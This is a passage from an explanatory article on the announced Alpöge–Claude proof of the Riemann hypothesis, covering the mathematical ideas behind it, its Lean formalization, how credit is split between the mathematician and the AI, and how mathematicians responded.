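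The argument needs only one value of ε for each supposed zero, so it can use a different combination for each zero, and ε never has to be 0. The bound can also be much weaker than the one RH implies. At x = 1,000,000, a bound of x^0.55 would allow G to reach about 2,000, roughly forty times what RH allows.

### Reflection onto the line

So far the argument has excluded zeros only to the right of the line. The formula that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s) pairs any non-trivial zero of the zeta function on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. Every non-trivial zero therefore has real part exactly 1/2.

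A similar formula holds for Dirichlet L-functions when the character χ is primitive, meaning that it can't be obtained from a character with a smaller N by replacing some values with 0. The formula relates L(s, χ) to L(1 − s, χ̄), where the values of χ̄ are the complex conjugates of those of χ. The arithmetic half covers every primitive character, including χ̄, so neither function has zeros to the right of the line. The formula then implies that neither has zeros to the left of the line within the strip between 0 and 1.

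Every other character comes from a primitive one, and its L-function differs by only a few factors from Euler's product. For example, the character with N = 4 has a copy with N = 12 that is 0 at multiples of 3 as well as at even numbers. The L-function of the copy is the original one times

1 + 1/3^s.

This factor is zero when 3^s = −1. The size of 3^s is then 1, so the real part of s is 0. The first such zero above the real axis is at height about 2.86, and there are infinitely many more, but none is strictly inside the strip.

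*Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) already relies on this step. It handles an arbitrary character by applying Alpöge's theorem to the primitive character that induces it, which shows that every zero strictly inside the critical strip lies on the critical line.

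## Where does the bound on primes come from?

The hard part of Alpöge's proof is the upper bound on the centred prime sum. Alpöge says the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count solutions of equations modulo a prime number. Such equations have their own Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved long ago.

### A Riemann hypothesis for equations

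In the equation y² = x³ − x modulo 5, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and the two sides only need to leave the same remainder when divided by 5.

| x | x³ − x modulo 5 | Solutions y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

There are 7 solutions. One would expect about 5, because half of the nonzero remainders are squares, and each of those gives two values of y. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that for any odd prime p, the number of solutions of this equation differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 5, this bound is about 4.47, and the actual difference is 2.

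To see why this is a Riemann hypothesis, one also has to count solutions in larger number systems. The remainders modulo 5 form a field, which means that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them. There are larger fields with 25 elements, 125 elements and so on. In the field with 5^n elements, the equation has

5^n − α^n − ᾱ^n

solutions, where α = −1 + 2i and ᾱ = −1 − 2i. This gives 7 when n is 1 and 31 when n is 2. The equation has a zeta function that combines all these counts, and its zeros are the points s where 5^s equals α or ᾱ. The size of 5^s depends only on the real part of s, so the zeros have real part 1/2 exactly when α and ᾱ have size √5. They do, since 1² + 2² = 5.

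A crude bound is enough to prove this. Suppose that, for some constant C, the error in the count is at most C · 5^(n/2) for every n. If α or ᾱ were larger than √5, its powers would eventually outgrow the bound, however large C was. Neither can be smaller than √5, because their product is 5 and the other would then have to be larger.

### Stepanov's method

Stepanov's idea was to find a polynomial that vanishes many times at each solution. A polynomial vanishes m times at a point a if (x − a)^m divides it, and the largest such m is the multiplicity. If a nonzero polynomial of degree 12 vanishes 3 times at each point of a set, the set has at most 4 points.

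For the equation above modulo a large prime p, let S be the set of x for which x³ − x is a nonzero square. For example, modulo 5, S is {2, 3}. Each x in S gives two solutions, and the values 0, 1 and p − 1 give one each, so a bound on the size of S gives a bound on the number of solutions.

1. Write f for x³ − x. Build a polynomial from pieces of low degree multiplied by powers of x^p and by f^((p−1)/2), and leave the coefficients open.
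2. At every point of S, x^p equals x and f^((p−1)/2) equals 1. The conditions for vanishing m times therefore turn into conditions on polynomials of much lower degree. They are linear equations in the coefficients.
3. Use more coefficients than there are equations. The equations then have a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero.
4. Show that the resulting polynomial is not itself zero. Its degree divided by m is then an upper bound on the size of S.

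The third step works because multiplicity is easy to achieve here. The derivative of x^p is px^(p−1), which is 0 modulo p, so powers of x^p behave like constants when one differentiates the polynomial to check its multiplicity. They still add a great deal to its degree.

Up to a constant factor, the method bounds the size of S by p/2 plus an error of m + p/m. When p is about a million, the error depends on m as follows.

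| Multiplicity m | m + p/m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 10 | 100,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,010 |

The bound is useless for m = 1. It is strongest when m = √p, where it limits the error to about 2√p, as the Riemann hypothesis for the equation requires.

The lower bound comes from comparing y² = x³ − x with a second equation, gy² = x³ − x, where g is not a square modulo p. Each x gives exactly two solutions between the two equations, so together they have 2p. An upper bound on the number of solutions to one equation therefore gives a lower bound for the other. Modulo 5 with g = 2, the equations have 7 and 3 solutions, for a total of 10.

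### What is missing for whole numbers

For whole numbers, the natural counterpart of vanishing at a point is being divisible by a prime. In this sense 12 vanishes twice at 2 and once at 3, because 12 = 2² × 3. Multiplicity therefore has a meaning here too, but differentiation, which made it easy to work with, isn't available for whole numbers.

Suppose D is an operation on whole numbers that obeys the usual sum and product rules for derivatives, D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b) and D(ab) = aD(b) + bD(a). Putting a = b = 1 into the product rule gives D(1) = 2D(1), so D(1) = 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so by the sum rule its derivative is 0 too.

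Taking powers doesn't help either. Each prime factor of 12 appears m times as often in 12^m, but the logarithm of 12^m is also m times as large. Stepanov's polynomial is useful because it vanishes many times without having a correspondingly large degree.

### Bounding primes with a determinant

A determinant can give a bound with multiplicity one. The Vandermonde determinant of N different whole numbers is, apart from its sign, the product V of the differences between all pairs of them. Many of these differences must be divisible by small primes. If one sorts the N numbers by their remainders modulo n, at least

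(N/2)(N/n − 1)

pairs end up with the same remainder. When n is a prime or a power of a prime p, each such pair puts a factor p into V. Adding up the logarithms of all these factors gives

Σ Λ(n)(N/n − 1) ≤ (2/N) log V,

where n runs up to N and Λ is the von Mangoldt function. The left-hand side is exactly the sum over primes in G(N), before one subtracts the main term.

For the ten numbers from 0 to 9, V is 1! × 2! × … × 9!, and its logarithm is about 48.96. The right-hand side is then 9.79. The sum over primes, calculated above for y = 10, is 9.11, which is below the bound.

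For the numbers from 0 to N − 1, this method proves that G(N) is at most about 0.077N when N is large. When N is a million, this bound is about 77,000, whereas RH allows only about 48. The determinant gives the correct main term, but the error is much too large.

The example also shows why this type of argument gives only upper bounds. A nonzero whole number is at least as large as the product of the prime powers known to divide it, but it may have other factors. The determinants in Alpöge's proof are far more complicated than the one in the example. He obtained an early inequality from a determinant and describes it as Stepanov's method with multiplicity one. The problem was then to increase the multiplicity.

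### The sign argument

Alpöge also had a new argument for finite fields, which uses chains of variables. Let t be a function on the remainders modulo q with values between −1 and 1, and let M be the sum of all its values. For the equation y² = x³ − x, t(x) can be 1 if x³ − x is a nonzero square, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if it is zero. The number of solutions is then q + M, so M is the error to bound. When q = 5, M is 2.

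Now take k variables and join neighbouring ones in a chain:

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₍k−1₎x₍k₎.

Let N be the sum of t(x₁)t(x₂)…t(x₍k₎) over all choices for which the chain is 0 modulo q. Fourier analysis can pick out these choices. The sum of e^(2πiha/q) over all remainders h is q when a is 0 and 0 otherwise, so

qN = M^k + R.

The term M^k comes from h = 0, and R comes from all the other values of h.

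For example, take q = 5 and k = 3, and let t equal 1 at 2 and 3, and 0 elsewhere, so only 2³ = 8 triples count. The chain is x₂(x₁ + x₃), which is 0 modulo 5 for four of those triples, so the equation becomes 20 = 8 + 12.

R is easy to bound because each link of the chain acts as a Fourier transform. By Parseval's theorem, a Fourier transform on the remainders modulo q multiplies the overall size of a function by exactly √q. Applying this to each of the k − 1 links gives |R| < q^((k+3)/2).

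If M^k and qN always had opposite signs, they couldn't cancel each other, and M^k could be no larger than R. The bound on M would then be

|M| < q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)).

For ordinary numbers the signs need not be opposite, and in the example both terms are positive. The argument instead uses the larger fields with q^n elements, where M^k and qN each become a sum of n-th powers, like the −α^n − ᾱ^n above. The geometry of the equations determines the sign in front of the powers. If the coefficients in the chain are general enough, all the powers in qN have the opposite sign to those in M^k. The powers then can't cancel, so a bound on R for every n limits the size of each power.

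| Variables in the chain | Exponent in the bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.505 |
| 3,000 | 0.5005 |

With three variables the result is trivial, but longer chains bring the exponent as close to 1/2 as one likes. Alpöge calls this a "sign-only" proof of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, which is André Weil's theorem, and for equations in more variables, which is Pierre Deligne's. The proof is short enough for a specialist to reconstruct from a footnote. For whole numbers, he needed replacements for both the links and the sign.

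### Theta lifts in place of multiplicity

The links became theta functions. The simplest theta function is

θ(t) = Σ e^(−πn²t),

where n runs over all whole numbers, including negative ones and 0. It has a hidden symmetry: θ(1/t) is always √t times θ(t). For instance, θ(2) is about 1.0037 and θ(1/2) is about 1.4195, which is √2 times as much. Riemann used this symmetry to prove the formula that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s).

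Theta functions are among the simplest automorphic forms. An automorphic form is a function on a group of matrices, or on a space that the group moves around. Infinitely many of the group's transformations leave the function the same or change it in a simple way. These symmetries restrict the function so much that its values often contain information about whole numbers.

Some theta functions depend on two variables g and h, from two different groups, and are automorphic in each. One can use such a function to turn an automorphic form f on the first group into one on the second:

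F(h) = ∫ f(g) θ(g, h) dg.

This is a theta lift. It works like multiplying a vector by a matrix, with an integral in place of the sum. The result F is a function of h and inherits the symmetries that θ has in h. One can then lift F to a third group, and so on. A theta function joins each variable to the next in this chain of lifts, just as a factor e^(2πihxy/q) does in the finite-field chain.

Alpöge looked for a determinant whose entries were automorphic forms from the start, to use in place of the definite sign. He found one with multiplicity 2 on O(2, n), the group of changes of n + 2 coordinates that preserve a sum of two squares minus a sum of n squares. Further lifts increased the multiplicity. According to Maier, the chain in the finished proof runs between unitary groups. These are groups of complex matrices that preserve a similar expression in the squared absolute values of the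 coordinates.

For a prime sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge finds this length natural because each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity, though he gives no calculation. Stepanov's method supports this, since multiplicity m leaves an error of about m + X/m in that method. If m lifts did the same, the error would be smallest at m = √X, where it would be about 2√X.

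*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists chains of about √x theta lifts among the tools used to prove the bound x^(1/2 + 9ε), which is slightly weaker than this. The exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 1/2 but does not reach it, as with the finite-field chain.

### Differentiating on a curve with extra symmetry

Functions on a curve can be differentiated, unlike whole numbers, and for some curves repeated differentiation produces prime factors at a predictable rate. Alpöge used curves with complex multiplication. The curve y² = x³ − x is one of these. If (x, y) is a point on it, so is (−x, iy), because both sides of the equation change sign. Applying this map twice gives (x, −y), just as multiplying by i twice is the same as multiplying by −1. Most elliptic curves (curves of the form y² = a cubic in x, with no repeated root) have no such symmetry.

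As in Holtz's shorter argument, only the inert primes matter. Here these are the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. For an inert prime p, y² = x³ − x has exactly p solutions modulo p. The curve also has a natural derivative D, and applying it p times always gives a multiple of p. Alpöge had noted this second property by 9 October.

The lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight, provides the simplest example. Suppose that a point starts at the centre of the lemniscate and moves along it. When its distance from the centre is r, the length it has covered is

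u = ∫ dv/√(1 − v⁴),

where v runs from 0 to r. If the exponent were 2 instead of 4, r would be sin u. Here r is the lemniscate sine, sl(u), and the point with coordinates r and dr/du moves along the curve y² = 1 − x⁴. This curve also has complex multiplication, since replacing x by ix does not change the equation. The derivatives of sl(u) at u = 0 are whole numbers, and the first few after the first derivative that are not zero have the following sizes.

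| Order of the derivative | Size at 0 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 2² × 3 |
| 9 | 3,024 | 2⁴ × 3³ × 7 |
| 13 | 4,390,848 | 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 7 × 11² |
| 17 | 21,224,560,896 | 2⁸ × 3⁶ × 7² × 11 × 211 |

Each inert prime p divides the a-th derivative at least a/p times, rounded down. At order 17, this guarantees five factors of 3, two of 7 and one of 11, and the derivative actually has six factors of 3. The primes 5 and 13, which are not inert, don't divide any of these derivatives.

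A nonzero derivative must be at least as large as the product of its guaranteed factors, so a small derivative limits how many inert primes there can be. The lemniscate sine is a poor choice for this argument because it becomes infinite at some complex values of u, which makes its derivatives grow quickly. The logarithm of the a-th derivative is about a log a, and the guaranteed factors account for only half of that.

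Theta functions are never infinite, and their derivatives grow more slowly. The logarithm of the a-th derivative is usually about ½a log a, which is the size that the inert primes require. Alpöge notes that for a theta function on a curve with complex multiplication, the a-th derivative at 0 contains an inert prime p to the power

a/p + a/p³ + a/p⁵ + …,

apart from an error of at most about log a. Before one can speak of prime factors, one has to divide the derivative by the a-th power of a constant that depends on the curve. For the lemniscate, the corresponding constant is its total length, about 5.244 when the furthest point is at distance 1 from the centre.

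Alpöge's bound covers combinations of prime sums for every primitive character, so it takes much more than derivatives on one curve.

### Galois representations and Iwasawa theory

A determinant of automorphic forms begins as a collection of real or complex numbers, and it makes no sense to ask how often 7 divides an arbitrary real number. The proof therefore has to connect automorphic forms to algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Galois representations provide such a connection.

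A Galois symmetry rearranges the algebraic numbers in a way that preserves addition and multiplication. One, for example, swaps √2 and −√2. A Galois representation assigns a matrix to each symmetry so that performing two symmetries in succession corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For almost every prime p there is a symmetry called the Frobenius element, which is related to raising numbers to the p-th power. In the representation from y² = x³ − x, the Frobenius element for 5 has a matrix with determinant 5 and trace −2. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and 5 minus the trace is 7, the number of solutions of the equation modulo 5.

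Mathematicians working on the Langlands program have attached Galois representations to many kinds of automorphic form. The traces of the Frobenius elements match numbers calculated from the form, so a statement about these symmetrical functions becomes one about algebraic numbers and their prime factors.

The proof must also control how the parts of a representation can fit together, which Galois cohomology measures. A class group, which measures the failure of unique factorization, is a simple relative of the groups that occur there. For example, among the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b integers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. The class group here has two elements, but it would have only one if factorization were unique.

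In the 1950s Kenkichi Iwasawa studied how class groups grow in an infinite tower of number fields, each p times as large as the one before. He showed that from some level onwards, the part of the class group at level n that involves p has size

p^(μp^n + λn + ν),

where μ, λ and ν do not depend on n. If μ is 0, the growth is surprisingly slow. With p = 3, λ = 2 and ν = 0, the sizes at the first three levels are 9, 81 and 729. If μ were 1 instead, there would be extra factors of 27, 19,683 and about 7.6 trillion.

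*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* names Iwasawa-type bounds for Galois cohomology as one of the main tools behind the bound on primes. They probably stop small errors in the count of prime factors from building up along the chain. The chain has √X lifts, so an error that doubled at each step would become far too large, but one that grew slowly could fit into the factor x^(9ε). No one has yet published an account that tracks these errors through the whole chain.

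Maier also mentions relative trace formulas among the ingredients. A relative trace formula calculates one quantity in two ways, as a sum over automorphic forms and as a sum of more explicit integrals. Its simplest analogue is the fact that the diagonal entries of a matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has diagonal entries 2 and 2 and eigenvalues 3 and 1, and both pairs add up to 4.

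### Inequality (M)

Rubinstein has gone furthest in turning the Lean code into ordinary mathematics. His working guide restricts the proof to the zeta function, which removes general Dirichlet characters from the final statement, and tries to present it in the style of classical number theory. He deduces RH from an upper bound, labelled (M), which has the same role as the bound on windows.

The first version of the guide, dated 21 November, was 164 pages. A day later, Rubinstein released a second version with another 101 pages. It defines the objects in the construction, works out the lemniscate case in full and reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses. He states these in classical terms, so an analytic number theorist can work on one without first learning Lean. He also marks the inputs he takes from the Lean code. Proving all thirteen hypotheses would complete a written proof of RH.

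The second version also includes a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses. A paper can cite such results without proving them. According to the Lean community, however, the archive depends directly only on Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude had to prove again any published theorem they used that Mathlib lacks, including much of the theory of automorphic forms and Galois representations. An error in the literature therefore can't have entered the proof through a citation, though it could still mislead someone who reads the guide.

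In a construction with repeated theta lifts, Holtz has restated the missing estimate using a single space of columns. Her version is useful because, unlike a determinant, it does not depend on the choice of basis. Doubling a column doubles the determinant but does not change the space the columns span.

A bound on the "signed finite-place contribution" remains in her version. The logarithm of a nonzero fraction is a sum of contributions from primes. For 12, these are 2 log 2 and log 3, and for 3/4 they are log 3 and −2 log 2. The finite places are the primes, and the contributions are signed because primes in the denominator contribute negative terms. The positive contributions give the wanted bound only if the negative ones do not cancel too much of them.

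### What people can explain so far

Mathematicians understand the two ends of the argument much better than the middle.

| Step | What people can explain |
|---|---|
| Stepanov's method over finite fields | Everything; it is in textbooks |
| The sign argument with a chain of variables | The main idea, from Alpöge's short sketch |
| The lemniscate case | Rubinstein has worked it out in full |
| Theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory in general | Specialists know the published theory |
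| How about √X lifts combine to give enough multiplicity | An outline; the details are only in the Lean code |
| Inequality (M) and the bound on windows | The statements; the complete proofs are only in the Lean code |
| From the bound to RH | Everything, with written arguments and a separate check in Lean |

The gaps do not cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean community's certification also covers the steps that no one can yet explain. On 22 November, according to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, including Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, argued that a proof once required its author's understanding but no longer does, and concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin."

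Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of the Cambridge mathematics department to hear Thorne, an expert on automorphic forms and Galois representations, talk about the proof.

Other people are trying to navigate the archive, which contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* maps the files and highlights those that seem to belong to each step of Alpöge's timeline. It relies on a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who searched the code for revealing names and read parts of it. The map labels each match clear, plausible or weak, and describes the whole blueprint as one reader's interpretation.

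Even the subject of a file can be hard to determine. The map uses a program to guess each file's area of mathematics, and the program's guesses match a language model's reading only about half the time. The longest chain of files in which each imports the next has 203 links, so a reader who starts from the final theorem may have to go back through many files to find where an idea first appears.

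## What did Alpöge do, and what did Claude do?

Alpöge says in the Remark that he found the analogy that led to the Riemann proof, and that Claude did most of the technical work of turning it into a proof. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Remark came without transcripts, and nobody else has given a first-hand account of the work, so this division rests on his word. He works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it. But crediting Claude also reduces his own share of the credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

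### From 6 October to 16 November

Claude compiled the Remark's dated outline. It replaced a long stream-of-consciousness account of the discovery after a mathematician Alpöge trusts advised him to get to the point. The outline's entries include dates and formulas but rarely include who had the idea, so the last column here is based on the rest of the Remark.

| Date | Step | Who, as far as Alpöge says |
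|---|---|---|
| 6 October | A determinant argument related to Stepanov's method | OpenAI published it, and Alpöge recognised the connection |
| From 6 October | An inequality from a determinant, which amounts to Stepanov's method with multiplicity one | He doesn't say |
| 9 October | Prime factors from repeated differentiation on a curve with complex multiplication | He doesn't say |
| From 19 October | The sign argument for finite fields | Alpöge |
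| 20 October | The final switch to the centred prime sum | He doesn't say |
| Later | A determinant of automorphic forms with multiplicity 2 | Alpöge had been looking for one; he writes that "we" saw it |
| Later | A chain of about √X theta lifts | Claude |
| 16 November | GRH | Mostly Claude in the last stages |

Alpöge calls finite fields a "toy setting". He says he had steered himself and Claude towards combining two quite different ideas there. The one he calls "new and shocking" is the sign argument, and the other is evidently Stepanov's use of multiplicity.

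A footnote shows some of the thinking behind the sign argument. The argument started from an average over a family of characters. A law about Gauss sums, which are sums of roots of unity, then led to an expression that joins every variable to every other. Alpöge simplified this to a chain, in which each variable is joined only to its neighbours. He compares the result to a construction by Ofer Gabber in one of Nicholas Katz's arguments. The footnote is dense but reads like the work of someone who knows the subject, unlike the entries that he warns might make no sense.

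He then guided the work to the analogous case for whole numbers, where automorphic forms replace functions on a finite field. He says Claude began to awe him at this stage, and did so tens of times. He describes one of these moments, when Claude proposed the length of the chain. Once they had multiplicity 2, he says, he was sure they would succeed, but he was also out of his element.

The timeline covers 41 days. Alpöge mentions all-nighters and a physical toll but does not say how many hours he worked in total. He had already been working with Claude on other problems for months.

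### What the proof owes to others

The first entry in the timeline acknowledges a debt to a competitor. Mowshowitz identifies it as a reference to an announcement by OpenAI, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, confirms that the company released hundreds of papers on 6 October. Alpöge singles out what he calls "the Siegel argument", presumably about the real zeros close to 1 named after Carl Ludwig Siegel. Another method gave a strictly stronger result, so OpenAI could easily have left the argument out. Alpöge praises the company's taste in including it, because he immediately recognised it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

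OpenAI had come closer to the Riemann hypothesis than that. One of its papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine reported in October. This hypothesis states that every zero has a real part below some fixed number smaller than 1. It may be the stronger result Alpöge had in mind.

OpenAI's result on the Ehrhart conjecture impressed him because the model had accurately handled solutions of the difficult, nonlinear Monge–Ampère equation. He noticed this while working out a remaining case himself.

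Alpöge thanks several colleagues, including Ralph Furman and Jarred Sumner, who had both been involved in Claude's earlier work on the zeta function. He doesn't say what any of them contributed to the November proof. The proof relies most heavily on the published literature. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whose comments Torres summarises, thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

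### Claude's attempt in August

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2% during the attempt.

The idea goes back to Hugh Montgomery. In 1973 he showed that if RH is true, the average multiplicity of the zeros is at most 4/3, where a zero of multiplicity m counts m times in the average. Let s be the share of zeros that are simple, meaning that their multiplicity is 1. All the others have multiplicity at least 2, so

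s + 2(1 − s) ≤ 4/3,

which makes s at least 2/3. Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* reaches the same conclusion without assuming RH, and a better choice of weights improves two thirds to 67.25%.

Montgomery needed RH because a sum in his argument might not be positive if some zeros were off the line. Claude allowed for such zeros with a matrix inequality that uses the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares to show that many eigenvalues are nonzero. For example, if the eigenvalues add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five eigenvalues are nonzero, because the squares of four numbers that add up to 10 come to at least 25. The proof relies heavily on recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, and on a 2000 paper by Bombieri.

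Sumner, who ran the attempt, is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, copies of Claude that each worked on part of the problem. They ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks, and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped, because Claude had at first doubted it could make progress.

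One subagent's record shows how little of the direction came from people. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reports that the subagent worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes on the night of 3 August, on instructions from the Claude running the session. It found that the idea it had been given did not work, then turned the same mathematical object round and claimed a new result by a route nobody had suggested.

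People did more once there was a result to check. Alpöge and Furman studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, worked with Claude on a Lean version.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a solution.

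### The model and its cost

In the Remark, Alpöge refers to the system only as "Claude". Tao describes the system behind the Riemann proof as an internal AI model, so Anthropic had presumably not released it. Alpöge gives no version number, token count or cost.

The August run used 31 million output tokens. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used about 130 billion in September, roughly 4,000 times as many. The Riemann proof probably took far more tokens than the August run, if only because of its length. Writing out the archive's 17 million lines once would take 170 million tokens, at ten tokens a line. Claude may have used fewer by generating repetitive parts with scripts or reusing older code, but failed attempts would have added to the total.

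### The other November proofs

For the fluid proofs, the authors have said much less about who did what.

| Result | People | What the people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH and GRH | Alpöge | Chose the analogy and steered the early work | Most of the later technical steps |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Buckmaster had described the general method in July | Claude helped throughout |
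| Unforced Euler blow-up | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Produced a readable paper; Coiculescu published the Lean code | "Heavy AI assistance", in Tao's words |
| Shorter Lean proof of GRH | Sernau and colleagues | Gave directions and suggestions | Claude wrote all the code and documentation |

Tao described the Euler proof as "written" by its authors and the Navier–Stokes proof as "generated" by Alpöge and Buckmaster. This distinction fits the state of the two papers, but it is little evidence of where the ideas came from. Buckmaster's July talk is the best evidence of a human contribution to the Navier–Stokes proof, but it doesn't show who found the particular flow or the estimates around it.

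### Skill or access?

Calegari, writing as Persiflage, thought Alpöge had perhaps been better than any other individual at getting AI to prove new theorems. Calegari did not know how much of this came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, "but surely some of both?"

Alpöge was well prepared. He is a number theorist and a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, according to Maier, and as a student he secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool that might bear on it. He also had results in other fields. *Anthropic挑战黎曼猜想失败，但意外刷新一项数学纪录* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that in July he used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. He and Buckmaster used OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude for the September fluid proofs, so not everything he has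 done can be credited to Anthropic's internal models.

The August attempt is the closest thing to a test of what Claude could do without Alpöge. It used an unreleased model and had the same goal, but no mathematician chose the route. Anthropic's published list of the approaches Claude gave up includes a "theta tower", marked "no escape", and one based on Iwasawa theory. Theta lifts and Iwasawa theory both became central to the November proof. The ideas may have been quite different in detail, but it seems that Claude could choose the right kind of tool in August and did not find a way to make it work.

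This comparison has two weaknesses. Alpöge's model may have been better than the one in August, and he worked with it for six weeks, whereas Sumner's second session took a day and a half.

OpenAI's September run also suggests that a strong model was not enough. The company set its internal model to work on the Riemann hypothesis too and announced no proof. But it moved agents off the other problems within days, so they had little time to find one.

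The case that access to Claude mattered is just as strong. In August, someone with no mathematical training got a new record for the zeta function out of Claude, mainly by encouraging it. Anthropic could also produce formal proofs on a scale that no university could match. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted on 9 September that the company had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem the week before and that this had "hardly caused a stir". Alpöge's skill cannot account for the parts of the Riemann proof that he doesn't understand, which depended on what the model could do.

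Very few number theorists of Alpöge's standing had an unreleased model to work with for weeks. Some of the others might have done as well with the same access, so his record can't show whether he is unusually good at directing AI or had unusual access to it.

Quanta Magazine concluded that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed its human guide's expertise. According to Torres, the magazine contrasted it with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. But outsiders have had trouble judging the guidance. One expert told Quanta that the Remark "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

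Most plausibly, Alpöge and Claude were both necessary in the autumn of 2026. Alpöge's knowledge mattered most in October, when he recognised Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument and chose where to take it, and Claude mattered most in November. No one knows how far the same model would have got without him. Anthropic could test this by giving it the problem with no guidance, but the version tested would have to be cut off from the internet and trained before 20 November, since any later one may have been trained on the proof.

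### Whose name is on the proofs?

Alpöge signed the Remark alone and wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". The fluid papers also have only human authors. Claude's August paper on the zeta function has the byline "Claude, Anthropic" and does not list Sumner or any other person as an author.

Quanta Magazine found that the large AI companies follow different rules for authorship. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while OpenAI has signed everything since May with the company's name. A spokesperson said one paper listed no individual names because it came from the work of everyone at OpenAI. Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

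Under the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, only humans can receive credit or bear responsibility, and authors should disclose their use of AI. The Remark follows both rules, although Alpöge writes about Claude as if it were another person. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers sees a difficulty with reserving credit for humans. In July he argued that no human should get credit for OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane, even though the model had used mathematics that people had developed.

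David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that authorship used to combine several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and taking responsibility for mistakes. No single author has filled all these roles for the Riemann proof. Alpöge had some of the ideas and Claude had others. Alpöge has taken responsibility for the result and promised to explain it, but he cannot yet answer questions about all of it.

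Calegari first compared the discovery to taking a book off a shelf in a library that contains every possible book. After a reader objected, he agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and added that he did not know how to judge the achievement. Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof". Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, often replaces the usual byline with "Contributed by". It requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

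## How did mathematicians respond?

After the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians argued more about how much a proof is worth when nobody can explain it than about whether this one was correct. That argument began in September, over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI published that proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao was among them. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems to test how good their models are. In their view, solving such a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

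Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example of the difference. Very little else in mathematics depends on whether the theorem is true. Andrew Wiles's proof is important because he had to connect a large class of elliptic curves with automorphic forms, and number theorists have used his methods ever since. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because people could hardly find one without learning a lot. It is much less reliable if a model can produce the solution without anyone learning why it works.

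Tao had made a similar argument that summer in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", by which he means explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and finally finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

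The November releases repeated much of what the medallists had complained about. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem, and an employee of an AI company released a proof of it that nobody could explain. Anthropic had also used the problem much like a benchmark in August, when Claude tried and failed to solve it. The Navier–Stokes paper came out in a hurry, without the calculation it depends on.

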